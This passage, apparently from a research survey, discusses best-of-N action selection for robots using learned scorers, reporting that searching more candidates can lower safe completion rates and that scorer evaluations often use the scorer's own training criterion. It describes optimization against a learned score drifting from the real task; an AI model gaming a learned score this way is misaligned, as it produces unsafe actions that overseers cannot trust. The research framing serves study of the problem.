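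A larger search may be unsafe even when searching 16 or 32 candidates brings gains. Khattar and colleagues found that, in one group of tasks tested with an inaccurate simulator, the share of attempts completed safely fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. RoboMonkey's developers tested their scorer with up to 64 candidates on recorded data and found no such decline, while a rival scorer got worse beyond eight. But they measured success by closeness to the demonstrator's action, which is also how the scorer had learned to rank actions. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robot scorers, notes that such evidence usually comes from each scorer's own developers, and that researchers have hardly studied how far a robot can optimize a learned score before the score stops reflecting the task.
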